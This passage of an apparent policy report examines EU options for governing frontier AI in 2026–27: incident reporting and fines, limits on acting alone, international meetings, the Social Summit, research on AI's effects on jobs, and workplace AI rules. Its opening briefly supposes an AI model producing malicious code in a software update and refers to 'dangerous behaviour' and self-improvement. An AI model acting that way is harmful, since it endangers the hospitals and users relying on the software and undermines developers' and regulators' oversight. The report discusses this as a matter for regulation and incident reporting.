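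7. **A fine.** If the company broke its duties, for example by skipping the tests, the Commission can fine it after hearing its defence. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

Under EU cybersecurity law, the hospitals must also warn national authorities within 24 hours, so Spain's cybersecurity authorities might know about the attack before the AI Office does. How quickly they share the news could matter more than the American company's deadline.

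If an engineer at the Spanish firm found the malicious code before the update went out, nobody would be harmed, so the American company might not have to report anything. But the near miss could reveal the same dangerous behaviour. Airlines report near misses as well as crashes, and EU lawmakers could require AI developers to do the same.

### What the EU can do alone

The EU can do more about safety tests than about the speed of development.

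| Step | Can the EU do it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce duties for models sold in Europe | Yes | The Commission already has the powers |
| Test models and pay independent evaluators | Yes | It needs money and specialists, but no new law |
| Warn of new dangers early | Partly | Other countries may see an incident first |
| Limit training or slow self-improvement | No | Most of it happens in the United States and China |
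| Check that everyone keeps an agreement | No | Inspectors would need access to American and Chinese data centres |

The Commission's power to take a model off the market would be hard to use. European customers would lose access, as they did during the American cut-off in June 2026, but this time the EU would be responsible. A company that did not want to follow EU rules could also keep its best model out of Europe. The Commission's threats will be more credible if European companies have a good alternative.

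An order to withdraw a Chinese model cannot remove the copies that Europeans have already downloaded. The EU would therefore have to find dangerous abilities before release, which requires the Chinese developer's cooperation.

Von der Leyen wants to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) also reported that she promised closer safety cooperation with these countries. They are sensible partners for testing, and the British government has one of the world's most experienced testing teams. But the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom could not slow frontier AI development together, because the largest American and Chinese developers are based elsewhere.

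The prospects of agreement with Washington are mixed. At the G7 summit in June, von der Leyen said the United States and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI" (The Sun Daily, 2026, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’*). In September, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen argued that the US was arriving at the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws, but she was speaking at a summit where the US government argued the opposite (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

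Virkkunen has a point about the states. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as the EU does. A developer that already writes such reports for California will find it easier to write them for the EU. But no state can sign a treaty with China, so an international limit on AI training would still need the federal government.

### Where an EU position could be used in 2027

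If the leaders agree on a common line in February, EU representatives could take it to several international meetings that year.

| Meeting in 2027 | Who takes part | What the EU could seek |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit in Geneva, hosted by Switzerland | Governments, companies and researchers from around the world, usually including the US and China | Common tests, or support for an oversight body |
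| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York | All UN members | Backing from countries that do not build frontier models |
| G7 summit, chaired by the United States | Seven large democracies and the EU | An agreement with Washington on testing |
| G20 summit, chaired by the United Kingdom | Large economies, including China and the US, plus the EU and the African Union | A first political commitment that includes both |

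The Geneva summit looks like the best place for detailed safety proposals, since the series began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on the risks of frontier AI. At later summits, governments paid more attention to investment and innovation. China signed the 2025 Paris declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to. Even a statement that everyone signs is worth little if it contains no commitments that others can check.

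The EU would have a better chance of reaching agreement with a narrow request. For example, it could ask governments to recognise one another's test results. Developers would save time by not repeating the same test in the EU, the UK and Canada, and regulators would learn more. A worldwide limit on computing power would be a much bigger commitment for the United States and China, and each would want proof that the other was complying.

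### The 2027 Social Summit

The Commission's September list includes a summit that von der Leyen would host with the president of the European Council. It is almost certainly the Social Summit that Costa mentioned in Dublin. Neither leader has given a day or place in these announcements.

The summit is meant to uphold the European Pillar of Social Rights, a set of 20 principles on matters such as training, fair pay and working conditions. EU institutions proclaimed the pillar at a social summit in Gothenburg, Sweden, in 2017. Costa hosted the next such summit in Porto in May 2021, when he was prime minister of Portugal.

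His remark in Dublin about the need for trust may explain why he wants AI on the programme, since people who expect AI to take their jobs have little reason to trust it. Resistance from staff could also slow the business adoption that the leaders want. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), the Commission president described a "dizzying speed of change and technology" that was affecting people's jobs and livelihoods. She also said that unemployment was near record lows.

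### Has AI cost jobs in Europe?

Low unemployment does not show that AI is harmless to workers. Europe's ageing population, for example, can keep unemployment down even while companies cut some kinds of jobs. To measure AI's effect, researchers have to compare workers or firms that use AI with similar ones that do not.

In the most detailed European study of this kind, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including software developers, journalists and customer support staff. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with changes for those whose employers did not.

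Chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or working hours in any of the 11 occupations, and the results rule out an average change of more than 1%. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. Denmark is a good place to look for early effects because its businesses are among Europe's most frequent users of AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues, whose estimate of a 4% productivity gain covers firms across the EU, found no fall in employment at companies that adopted AI. They concluded that AI was helping workers produce more instead of replacing them, at least in the short run. The two studies used very different data, which makes their agreement more convincing.

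AI may reduce employment among young people first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that, after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

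These findings can all be true. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 2% of all employees. If their employment fell by 13%, total employment would fall by less than 0.3%, which could easily go undetected in a study of average firms. Companies can also cut costs by hiring fewer graduates without dismissing anyone, and a survey of people who already have jobs provides little information about those who never got one. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the American decline. EU governments would still be wise to watch graduate hiring more closely than overall unemployment.

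All these results are also old by AI standards. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, when most people used chatbots to answer questions or draft text. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The studies are good evidence that the first wave of chatbots did not cause large job losses in Europe, but much weaker evidence about how AI will affect jobs in 2027.

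### Rules on AI at work

Some rules already limit how employers can use AI. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to put into law an EU directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app. Under that directive, only a human can decide to dismiss a worker or suspend an account. The Omnibus delayed the AI Act's broader rules on software for hiring, promoting and monitoring staff until December 2027.

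The main proposal still to come is the Quality Jobs Act. Von der Leyen announced it in September 2025 and presented it as a matter of "basic social justice", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. A year later she promised it by the end of 2026, saying it would develop skills, improve jobs and give workers "a fair chance". The Commission first consulted employers and trade unions in December 2025, asking among other topics about AI at work and algorithmic management, software that assigns, monitors or rates work. That same month, the European Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management.

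Employers and unions disagree about how much to add to existing rules. Unions want workers to have a say before software starts to monitor them, and a right to have a human review important decisions. Employers reply that data protection law and the AI Act already cover much of this, and that another law would slow adoption, especially in small companies. Employers are right about the overlap, but the AI Act will not require much of them before December 2027, and it contains little on whether staff can negotiate over a new system.

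Most of the likely content of the Quality Jobs Act would need the support of Parliament and a qualified majority of ministers. If the Commission publishes the act in December 2026, Parliament and ministers might agree on it in 2028. Governments usually get two years to turn a directive into national law, so workers might have to wait until 2030. The Social Summit would take place during the negotiations.

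### What a summit declaration can change

Leaders could use a declaration from the Social Summit to tell their ministers to finish the Quality Jobs Act by a certain date, set targets that let outsiders measure progress, and promise national spending on retraining. Employers and unions could also make commitments, such as consulting staff before introducing AI.

A declaration creates no rights that a worker could use in court, and it cannot stop a company from cutting jobs. It provides no money unless governments put some in their budgets. The EU treaties also exclude pay and the right to strike from the EU's social legislation. EU laws on protection against dismissal need the agreement of every government, so the leaders could not promise a European right to keep a job that AI can do.

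Porto is a useful precedent. In 2021 the leaders backed targets of having 78% of people aged 20 to 64 in work and 60% of adults in training every year by 2030. Employment had nearly reached its target by 2024, at about 76%, though a strong labour market probably contributed more than the declaration did. The training target matters more for people whose work AI might change. Only about 40% of adults took part in training in 2022, and neither the declaration nor the EU could make employers give their staff time off to learn.
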